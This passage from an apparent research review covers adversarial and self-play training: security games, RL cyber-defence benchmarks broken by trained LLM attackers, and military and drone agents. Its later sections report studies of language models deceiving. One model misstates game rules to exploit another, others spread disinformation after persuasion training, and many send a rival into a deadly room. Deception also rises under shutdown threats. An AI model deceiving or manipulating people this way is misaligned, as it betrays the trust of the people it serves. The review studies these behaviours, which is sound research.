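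| Defender's schedule | Attack on the terminal earns | Attack on the car park earns | Attacker's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the terminal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Flip a coin | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Guard the terminal two-thirds of the time | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Researchers call this a security game. The defender, called the Stackelberg leader, commits to a schedule first, and the schedule still works after the attacker learns its probabilities.

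Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California turned the idea into working software. From 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to decide when to set up checkpoints on the approach roads and which terminals to patrol with dogs. From 2011, PROTECT scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston, and the Coast Guard later extended it to other ports. PROTECT allowed for attackers who make mistakes and don't always choose the best target.

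Attacks were too rare, both before and after, to measure the effect by counting them. For ARMOR, the researchers calculated how its schedules would fare against an attacker and compared them with simpler random ones. For PROTECT, they compared patrol records from before and after its introduction and found that a visible weekly pattern had disappeared. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers also judged the port harder to attack than before. This is good evidence that the patrols became less predictable, but weak evidence that they prevented any attacks.

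In both programs, analysts estimated what each target was worth and an optimisation algorithm worked out the probabilities, so neither program learned by playing. The result is only as good as the estimates. If the car park were really worth 4 to the attacker, the two-thirds schedule would let the attacker gain 8/3 on average, which is worse for the defender than flipping a coin to choose which target to guard.

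### Training a network defender

A network defender faces too many possible situations for anyone to calculate a schedule like this. It has to read a stream of alerts, most of them false, and decide which computers to isolate or reinstall. Researchers therefore train defenders by reinforcement learning. They use simulators because an agent can't learn by trial and error during real break-ins.

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, which use the open-source simulator CybORG. As *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains, the organisers supply the attackers and the entrants build a defender. The second challenge, CAGE 2, has a network of 13 computers in three sections. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), the attacker starts among the users' computers and has to work through the enterprise section to reach its target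 in the operational section. The defender loses points for every computer it restores to a clean state and every computer the attacker controls, so a perfect score is 0.

The standard challenge doesn't use self-play. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that the attacker must use one of three fixed strategies, and a defender can score well by learning the patterns in those three. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that after a small, realistic change, the score of one leading defender, from Cardiff, fell by 1,982% in the worst case, meaning it lost roughly 21 times as many points. Defenders that represented the network as a graph of connected computers coped better with unfamiliar attackers.

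Defenders may also have learned the simulator's faults. *CybORG++* (2024) lists several bugs in CAGE 2 that probably affected the defenders' strategies, including one that treated one type of decoy as another.

### What a CAGE 4 score is worth

In CAGE 4, the latest of the four challenges, a team of defenders protects a larger network against a scripted attacker. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. KEEP uses a graph network, and H-MARL Expert divides the job into smaller tasks. Their published scores are −193.68 and −129.53, and Rice and colleagues got similar results when they reran both.

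H-MARL outscores KEEP mostly by ordering fewer restorations, so its lead is weaker evidence of skill at stopping attackers than it seems. The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the challenge's own table of rewards. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders.

A single published agent can also mislead readers about its training method. Rice and colleagues fixed two faults in KEEP's training program and ran it three times from different random starting points. The three resulting agents had average scores ranging from −190 to −317, and only the best matched the published agent.

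They then made the scripted attacker harsher by hand. It had the same actions available but took control of computers faster, returned more often to those it already controlled, and spent more time doing damage. Both defenders lost about six times as many points.

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, went further and trained a separate attacker against each finished defender, which stayed frozen, as in the attacks on KataGo. A small language model read a summary of earlier attacks and proposed a new strategy, a second model turned the strategy into code, and the code ran against the defender in a sandbox. The first model improved through reinforcement learning, based on how far each attack got.

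| Defender | Standard script | Harsher script | Attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | −850 |

The first two columns come from Rice and colleagues and the last from Masukawa and colleagues, whose figures for the standard script were close, at −202 and −133. For H-MARL, a few hand-made changes did as much damage as a trained attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote those changes in Trident's format, so they had a good idea of where to look, but an attacker would still need to do little to match them.

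In the Trident experiments, the trained attackers increased the losses of the four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%, compared with 183% for the same language model without the training. In CyberWheel, a different simulator where higher scores are better, the defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36.

Masukawa and colleagues also trained a more conventional attacker, which used a small neural network to choose its actions one at a time. It increased losses in CAGE 4 by only 36% on average. Against a second version of H-MARL, it did less damage than the standard script: the defender scored −315 against it and −941 against the script. A developer who tested that defender only with the conventional attacker would have thought it fairly safe, but its score fell to −2,242 against the language-model attacker. In CyberWheel, the conventional attacker did slightly more damage than the language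 model, so neither attacker could reliably substitute for the other.

These defenders had trained against fixed attackers, so their failure shows what happens without adversarial training and is not evidence that such training fails in network security. Masukawa and colleagues suggest training new defenders against their attackers but didn't do so.

### Training both sides, and leaving the simulator

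Some researchers do train both the attacker and the defender. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses PSRO, which builds up a pool of policies for each player. Simulating every pairing of an attacker with a defender again takes the most computation.

Lanier and colleagues simulate only the pairings of policies most likely to change the equilibrium and predict the results of the rest with a model trained on earlier simulations. They tested this on two simulators, one of which includes computers run by language-model agents that an attacker can hijack through prompt injection. When they could run only a few simulations, their method found less exploitable equilibria than the alternatives. But they define exploitability relative to the other policies in the pool, so an equilibrium with low exploitability could still be vulnerable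 to a damaging attack that nobody has trained yet.

Developers can also save money by using a faster simulator. Lanier and colleagues warn that faster simulators usually leave out details of computers, programs and network traffic, and these details may matter on a real network.

Even moving an agent from one simulator to another can be hard. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attack agents in CyberWheel and ran them without further training in a similar simulator, NetSecGame. They matched the two simulators' observations and actions by hand. One agent won 99.1% of the time in CyberWheel but 47.4% in NetSecGame, where random actions won 0.2% of the time.

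Saika and colleagues also trained a network to make the two simulators' observations look alike. This reduced the gap between the two win rates from 52 percentage points to 15, but only because the agent got worse in the simulator it was trained in. Its win rates were 60.5% in CyberWheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame. The extra network helped much more in a less similar simulator, raising the win rate from 0% to 100% in a 20-game test. These agents were all attackers, so we can't tell from the experiments how well a defender would transfer.

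Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. When companies automate their responses, they usually use fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a computer when a particular warning appears. Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that companies increasingly use AI to detect threats, test their own defences and patch software, but this isn't evidence for game-theoretic training.

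### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

The best-known military result came in August 2020, at the AlphaDogfight Trials run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. An agent from Heron Systems, a small American company, won a tournament against other teams' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Heron had trained the agent by reinforcement learning in a league of competing agents, so the result was a success for training against opponents.

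The conditions favoured the agent:

- The simulator gave it the exact position and speed of the other aircraft, which a real aircraft has to estimate with sensors.
- The fights were one against one at close range, with guns only.
- The agent often flew straight at the pilot and fired head-on. US Air Force training rules forbid this because of the risk of collision.
- The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move.

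The result is strong evidence that a trained agent can outfly a good pilot in that simulator, but we can't infer much from it about modern air combat, in which pilots often have incomplete information and fire missiles at aircraft they can't see.

DARPA and the US Air Force then tested AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control but didn't have to during the dogfights. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights, which suggests how much a real aircraft differs from a simulator.

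DARPA said the agents had followed the safety rules for human pilots, but it didn't announce who won. The agents used machine learning, but DARPA didn't say in its announcement whether they had trained by self-play. The flights therefore show that a learned agent can control a fighter safely near another aircraft, but not that training against opponents made it better at fighting.

### Catching drones with nets

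Gavin and Bronz (2026) make a more useful comparison because they trained similar agents with and without a learning opponent. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, three simulated drones with nets had ten seconds to catch a fourth without crashing.

The main method was a version of fictitious play that favours difficult opponents, much like AlphaStar's matchmaking. Each side played half its games against the other side's latest policy and half against a pool of older ones. The chance of picking an older opponent was proportional to (1 − x)², where x was the policy's score against that opponent on a scale from 0 to 1. An opponent against which the policy scored 0.5 was therefore 25 times as likely to be picked as one against which it scored 0.9.

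The table shows how often each type of pursuer caught three types of evader, over 10,000 trials per pairing.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained by plain self-play | Evader trained against a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written guidance rules | 71.9% | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained against the scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Trained by plain self-play | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
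| Trained against a pool | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to beat hand-written rules, since pursuers trained only against the scripted evader did worse than the rules against all three evaders. When these pursuers chased the best evader, at least one crashed in about 84% of trials. The pool-trained pursuers did best against every evader.

The 88.4% figure is less impressive than it looks because the two sides had trained against each other. The 93.3% figure is better evidence because that evader came from a separate training run. The comparison doesn't include a new evader trained to beat the finished pursuers, which is the kind of test that exposed KataGo's weaknesses.

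The simulated task was also much easier than stopping a real drone. The arena had no obstacles, all the drones could manoeuvre equally well, and the pursuers knew exactly where the evader was. A penalty kept the evader in a central area measuring 12 by 12 by 6 metres. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and leave detection and tracking for later work.

### The "Mindgame" tournament

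Military planners also want AI opponents for training people. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a US Marine Corps competition in which people play computer wargames involving drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups. The AI opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, whose poker research appears in earlier sections.

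The Marine Corps says the opponent uses "computational game-theory techniques" to adapt its plans during the game, rather than following a script. It doesn't say whether the system learned by self-play, and a program can use game theory to search for good moves during a game without having trained against any opponent. The tournament was due to start on 1 December 2026 and run until April 2027, so it has no results yet.

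### Who should get a new model first?

Attackers and defenders increasingly use the same AI models, which gives the companies that release those models some influence over who wins. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and the University of Oxford have modelled this as a game. In Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, an AI company decides how long to give software vendors a new model before attackers can use it. The game then works like this:

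1. A vendor has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. About 11% of users install the patch each week, so everyone has it after nine weeks.
2. An attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can instead study the patch to work out what it fixed.
3. Each side attempts one step a week. A better model raises its chance of success.
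4. The attacker gains whatever the vendor loses, and both sides can see each other's progress. The game ends after 48 weeks.

Landolt and colleagues calculate the equilibrium by working backwards from the last week, without training any agents. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up these averages, using the paper's estimates for each model, gives the average time each side needs for one flaw.

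| Vendor's model | Attacker's model | Patch ready to install | Attack ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 weeks | 39.3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

On average, the vendor finishes first when both sides use GPT-4o, but the attacker does when both use Mythos, because the newer model speeds up writing attacks more than writing and testing patches. Users still take nine weeks to install a patch, however good the model is. If only the vendor has Mythos, the patch is again ready before the attack.

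The full game gives a similar result. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 a week, while the vendor's total losses hardly change. Landolt and colleagues compare this with the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In their main example, the AI company does best by giving vendors Mythos 24 weeks early, and attacks then fall to 0.27 a week.

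Landolt makes a stronger claim in idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a press release about the research. If attackers find new flaws faster than users install updates, he says, releasing a patch and withholding it can both do more harm than good. Releasing it shows attackers where the flaw was. In the model, an attacker with Mythos needs about 3.4 weeks to turn a patch into an attack, and only 38% of users have installed the patch by then. Withholding the patch leaves every user exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

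The paper doesn't calculate when withholding a patch becomes better than releasing it. By its estimates, releasing the patch is still much better if attackers would probably find the flaw without it. An attacker with Mythos needs about seven weeks to find and exploit an unpatched flaw, and could then attack every user for the remaining 41 weeks. A patch would close the flaw completely within nine weeks of its release.

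The case for early access is plausible, but the 24-week figure is too uncertain to take literally. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, estimated the success rates from published test results. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a delay costs an AI company, so they chose a figure, and a higher one shortens the head start. When they varied the success rates, some period of early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

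Weekly steps may also be too slow. The press release cites an estimate that the time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. The model also assumes that attackers can't steal the new model or get an equally good one from another company during the head start. If they could, the vendor would lose its advantage.

Anthropic has already tried something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview before any public release. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that early access helps a vendor that can patch quickly. But the figure doesn't measure how many attacks early access prevented, or how much it helped organisations outside the programme.

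## Does training to win make agents aggressive or deceptive?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that training to win makes agents greedy, aggressive or deceptive when the game rewards such behavior. We know much less about whether these agents also behave worse outside the game. No published study appears to have measured a language model's honesty or cooperation outside games before and after self-play, and compared the change with that in a similar model trained without an opponent.

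Reports about misbehaving game agents often fail to distinguish three kinds of behavior. An agent may make a harsh or deceptive move that the rules allow, such as a bluff in poker. It may exploit a flaw in the simulator that the designers overlooked. Or it may keep behaving harshly or dishonestly outside the game it trained on. Only the third shows that training changed the agent's general tendencies.

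### Why a bluff says little about honesty

In Kuhn poker, the three-card game from an earlier section, each player puts in one chip and gets one card. If the first player passes, the second can bet one more chip. Suppose the second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack a third of the time. When the first player holds the queen, three bets in four then come from a king. Calling costs 1 chip and wins 3 if the bet was a bluff, so on average it earns

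1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0

If the second player bluffed more often, the first player would profit by calling. If the second player never bluffed, the first player could safely fold every queen, and the second player would win less with a king. Equilibrium play therefore includes bluffing at a particular rate, and an agent trained to play close to equilibrium will learn to bluff. Both players know that the rules allow bluffing, so an agent's bluffing in poker is very weak evidence of how it would answer a customer's question.

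### Gathering and Wolfpack

Agents can also become aggressive because of a game's rules, even when aggression isn't directly rewarded. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained pairs of agents in a simple game called Gathering. An agent scored one point for each apple it collected, and the apples grew back after a delay. It could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, but it could leave the shooter alone with the apples.

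The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit kept a rival out. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. With enough apples, an agent couldn't collect them all even on its own, so it gained nothing by removing its rival.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey animal, and each earned more if both were close by at the capture. Leibo and colleagues tried networks of different sizes in both games. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that larger networks could learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering this was aggression, because an agent has to learn to aim at a moving rival but can collect apples while almost ignoring it. In Wolfpack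 it was cooperation, since hunting as a pair takes coordination and a wolf can hunt alone without much skill.

This is good evidence that more capable agents don't automatically become more aggressive. The networks were tiny by modern standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, but experiments with language models have produced a similar reversal. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three environments where harmful behaviour could raise the reward. Larger models were safer in some environments and exploited the reward more harmfully in others, depending on details such as the model's role and hints that it could game the task.

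Leibo and colleagues showed how incentives produce aggression, but they didn't test whether agents that learned to shoot each other over scarce apples were also aggressive in a different game.

### Hide-and-seek and the flaw in the physics

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known case of agents using a simulator in ways its designers didn't intend. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers by self-play (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step, every hider scored 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they weren't directly rewarded for doing so.

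| Games played, roughly | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
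| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but the seekers learned to ride on boxes, or "box surf". The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move with it. Some hiders also found a way to leave the arena, shielding themselves with boxes.

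None of this behavior was aggressive or deceptive in any useful sense. The agents had no information about which features of the simulator were intentional, and they earned the same reward for using a ramp cleverly as for exploiting a physics error. Competing against an opponent keeps pushing agents to find such errors long after a designer thinks the game is settled. In a simulated computer network or battlefield, an agent could win by a method that fails in reality or that nobody wanted it to learn.

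Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents' skills carried over to five other tasks in the same simulated world, such as counting hidden objects and building a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than untrained ones on three of the tasks. On shelter building, they reached the same final score but learned slightly more slowly, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill but couldn't use it in a new context without much more training.

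Aggressive or deceptive habits might transfer as poorly as this skill did. But these networks started from scratch and learned only one game. A language model uses the same network for games, customer service and coding, so training on one could more easily affect the others.

### Language models that learned to claim everything

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play to train several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on games where both players can gain. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and the moves relabelled A and B so that the models couldn't rely on having read about it. At first, all the models earned more than they would have if both players always defected, but during training they drifted towards constant defection.

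The researchers also designed Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game in which two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Which player values them more depends on two private hands of rock, paper or scissors, so the players need to talk. Each then states how many coins it wants. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

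The players score the most together when all ten coins go to the one who values them more. Because the roles vary from round to round, each player would average 50 points this way. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The self-play agents averaged exactly 27.5. They told each other truthfully which hand they held, but then claimed all the coins.

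These agents lost nothing by being honest, because the opponent would claim everything regardless of what they said. Lies were more useful against an opponent that believed them. When Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, the Qwen model began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by misstating the rules. Holding scissors against rock, the Qwen model would say that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted such claims. The two results suggest that training for reward produces lies when the opponent will believe them, though the researchers didn't measure how often the Qwen model lied.

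An obvious remedy is to reward both players for their combined score. Agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, a relative of the opponent-shaping methods in an earlier section. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average result. The method replaces the player's own advantage in the learning rule with

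own advantage now + β × γ × (other player's advantage now) × (discounted sum of own past advantages)

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If the game has been going well for the agent, the added term encourages moves that help the other player. If it has been going badly, the term discourages them. The result resembles tit for tat.

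| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-play agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the combined score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined-score agent against self-play agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against self-play agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment recovered most of the lost cooperation while losing little to a greedy opponent. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because it couldn't earn more by cheating. So an agent can be hard to exploit without being greedy, at least in these games. The method isn't dependable yet, since two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents and three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text.

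Training agents against their own older versions did not fix the problem by itself. Without the added term, the agents became greedy in every run. A mixed pool of opponents did encourage cooperation in the experiments by Weis and colleagues, but that pool included random fixed strategies that the agent had to identify during play, so it was much more varied than a pool of older copies of a greedy agent.

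### Learning to deceive is harder than it sounds

Social deduction games give some players a secret role and reward them for hiding it. In Werewolf, for example, the wolves win by persuading the villagers to vote out innocent players. These games should produce skilled liars if a reward for winning is enough to do so.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on six social deduction games against fixed language-model opponents. The models played both honest and deceptive roles, scoring 1 if their side won and 0 otherwise. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended around 0.38. In Avalon, a game about secret traitors, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In two other games, it ended at about 0.5 with little sustained improvement. It is hard to tell from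 a single win or loss at the end of a long conversation which remark helped.

More specific rewards worked better. When the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for identifying each player's secret team in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer votes when they were rewarded directly for doing so. Training to win may therefore make an agent better at detecting deception as well as at deceiving. The researchers did not test the models' honesty outside the games.

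*Evolving Deception* (2026) found a more worrying result in agents that adapted themselves over repeated contests. Agents optimised only for victory drifted towards deception, and their deceptive strategies worked better in new competitive scenarios than honest ones did. Honest agents could also win, but they had to argue harder and adapt more to each scenario. This is some evidence that deception can carry over from one contest to another, but it doesn't show that the agents would deceive in a task without an opponent.

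### Moloch's Bargain

Companies may also train language models to compete for people's attention, votes or money. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies this kind of competition. A model writes two messages, an audience picks the one it prefers, and the model learns from the choice. This differs from self-play because no opponent responds to the model's moves.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks:

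- In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description.
- In the election task, it wrote a short campaign speech from a real congressional candidate's biography.
- In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article.

The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters in turn. Many came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In a second set of experiments, the characters were defined only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence.

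El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate only the one of two messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In the text feedback method, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had written about the two messages, which was meant to teach it which parts of a message people liked.

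Every task included an instruction to be truthful. The sales prompt included the phrase "staying true to the provided description", and the other two required the model to stay faithful to the biography or the facts. But these instructions had no effect on the training reward, because the audience chose between messages without seeing the original description or article and so couldn't penalise invented details.

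GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The headline results are a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so a 6.3% rise in sales means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative, and the absolute rates look very different.

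| Problem | Model and method | Win rate against untrained model | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
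| Disinformation on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be noise. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. It judged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of them deceptive for the untrained Llama model, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after training. Most of the rise comes from the low first reading before training.

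Two of the headline pairings also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from text feedback. The 4.9% vote gain was Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4 points.

The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, and the counts hardly varied between checks. With the second audience, the rate also rose, from 2.70% to 4.79%. But "disinformation" here means only a number or statistic that GPT-4o flagged as missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. The test would miss a false statement that didn't contain a number.

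With the first audience, bad behaviour rose in nine of ten cases across the five kinds of problem and two models. With the second, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that the effect depends on the audience and on what is measured.

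The gains in persuasion carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This was close to the trained model's win rate with the simulated audience.

The experiments didn't include a model trained on the same number of messages with the winners picked at random. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose after rejection fine-tuning even though its sales hardly changed, so fine-tuning itself, rather than learning to please an audience, may cause some of the misrepresentation. The experiments are decent evidence that competing for approval can make a model less likely to follow an instruction to be truthful. But they suggest that the average effect is modest, and they tested each model only on the kind of writing it had trained for.

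### Does the behaviour carry over?

Language models in particular might carry behavior learned in games into other settings. El and Zou cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples made models harmful or deceptive in unrelated areas. Training to win might do the same if it rewards enough lying. But poker bluffs and Werewolf accusations are normal parts of those games, and a model may learn to use them only when playing.

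Several groups now use games to improve models' general abilities. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on zero-sum games to improve their reasoning, and *GIFT* (2026) continued this work and noted that earlier studies covered few kinds of games. These projects would be well suited to testing whether such training affects honesty, but neither seems to have led to a published comparison of models' honesty before and after training.

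Zhang, Rong and colleagues trained a Qwen2 model by self-play on six games. Afterwards, it won more often at the prisoner's dilemma, which it hadn't practised, so it had probably become more willing to betray its partner. This is only a small clue, because the test was also a game, the opponent moved at random, and the researchers scored the model by wins.

The closest thing to a before-and-after safety test of self-play involves *Absolute Zero* (2025), a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then solves them. The model has no opponent to defeat, although the paper's full title calls the method self-play. It earns rewards for inventing tasks it can learn from and for solving them correctly.

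Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Absolute Zero models built on 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They gave each model plainly worded harmful requests before and after training, and the share of safe answers fell in every model. When they repeated the training themselves and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

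This is a clear warning that a model can become less safe while practising something harmless, but it's weak evidence about competition. Shao and colleagues saw similar declines in two other systems that also trained without an opponent, on tasks or lessons generated for them. One of these, a computer-use agent called SEAgent, avoided phishing websites before training and clicked on them afterwards. Also, the tests measured whether models obeyed harmful requests, not whether they lied or bullied unprompted.

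Self-play can also make models safer. The Self-RedTeam models described earlier gave fewer harmful answers after playing against themselves, because a judge rewarded them for it. Together, these results suggest that which behavior is rewarded matters more than whether the model has an opponent.

To test the effect of training to win, researchers could train one copy of a model by self-play on zero-sum games and another for just as long on single-player puzzles, then give both ordinary tasks such as negotiating for a customer or reporting on their own work. Standard safety tests might not be enough, since Eshuijs and colleagues found that most failed to predict which models would misbehave after reinforcement learning.

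### How often models deceive anyway

The original model matters in such a comparison because language models can deceive in games without any extra training to win. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four models in a simulated world with four rooms. Three rooms held food, the fourth was a "death room", and only one model knew which was which. A model scored 2 for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other model, 0 for sharing it with more, and −1 for entering the death room.

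If the informed model warns everyone, the four players can spread across the three food rooms and average 1.5 points each. If it sends one player to the death room, the other three can have a room each and score 2. Deception therefore gains the informed model half a point on average and leaves the victim 2.5 points worse off. The informed model can also score 2 honestly by sharing the warning and negotiating for a room of its own.

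Nobody told the models to deceive, but the informed model did so in 73% of runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count staying silent as deception, and most of Grok's runs were of this kind. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another player. When the researchers told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models.

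The incentive to win doesn't always make agents deceptive. *Lying to Win* (2026) told three older models that they could lose a game, and the deception rate was at most 1.28%. Threatening them with shutdown raised it to 26.72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42.00% for Qwen3-235B, while GPT-4o never deceived.

Ordinary models differ so much in how often they cooperate that comparing two products can't isolate the effect of self-play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measured 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's.

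Developers may be able to reduce deception without knowing which part of training caused it. Casey and colleagues tried two remedies on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in the death-room game. Fine-tuning the model to answer honestly under pressure cut deception to 6% of runs, and adjusting its internal activations towards honesty while it played cut deception to zero.

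## When do trained agents escalate a conflict, and what prevents it?

A conflict escalates when each side answers the other with something more damaging, so one agent's habits only partly determine whether it happens. A reward for beating the opponent can make escalation each side's best choice even when it ruins both. But agents can also escalate without such a reward, or without any training.

### A crisis game scored two ways

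Suppose two states in a crisis choose simultaneously whether to hold back or escalate. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 0 if both escalate. If only one escalates, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. The table gives one state's score, then that score minus the other state's.

| Choice | Own score if the other holds back | Own score if the other escalates | Relative score if the other holds back | Relative score if the other escalates |
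|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Escalate | 4 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

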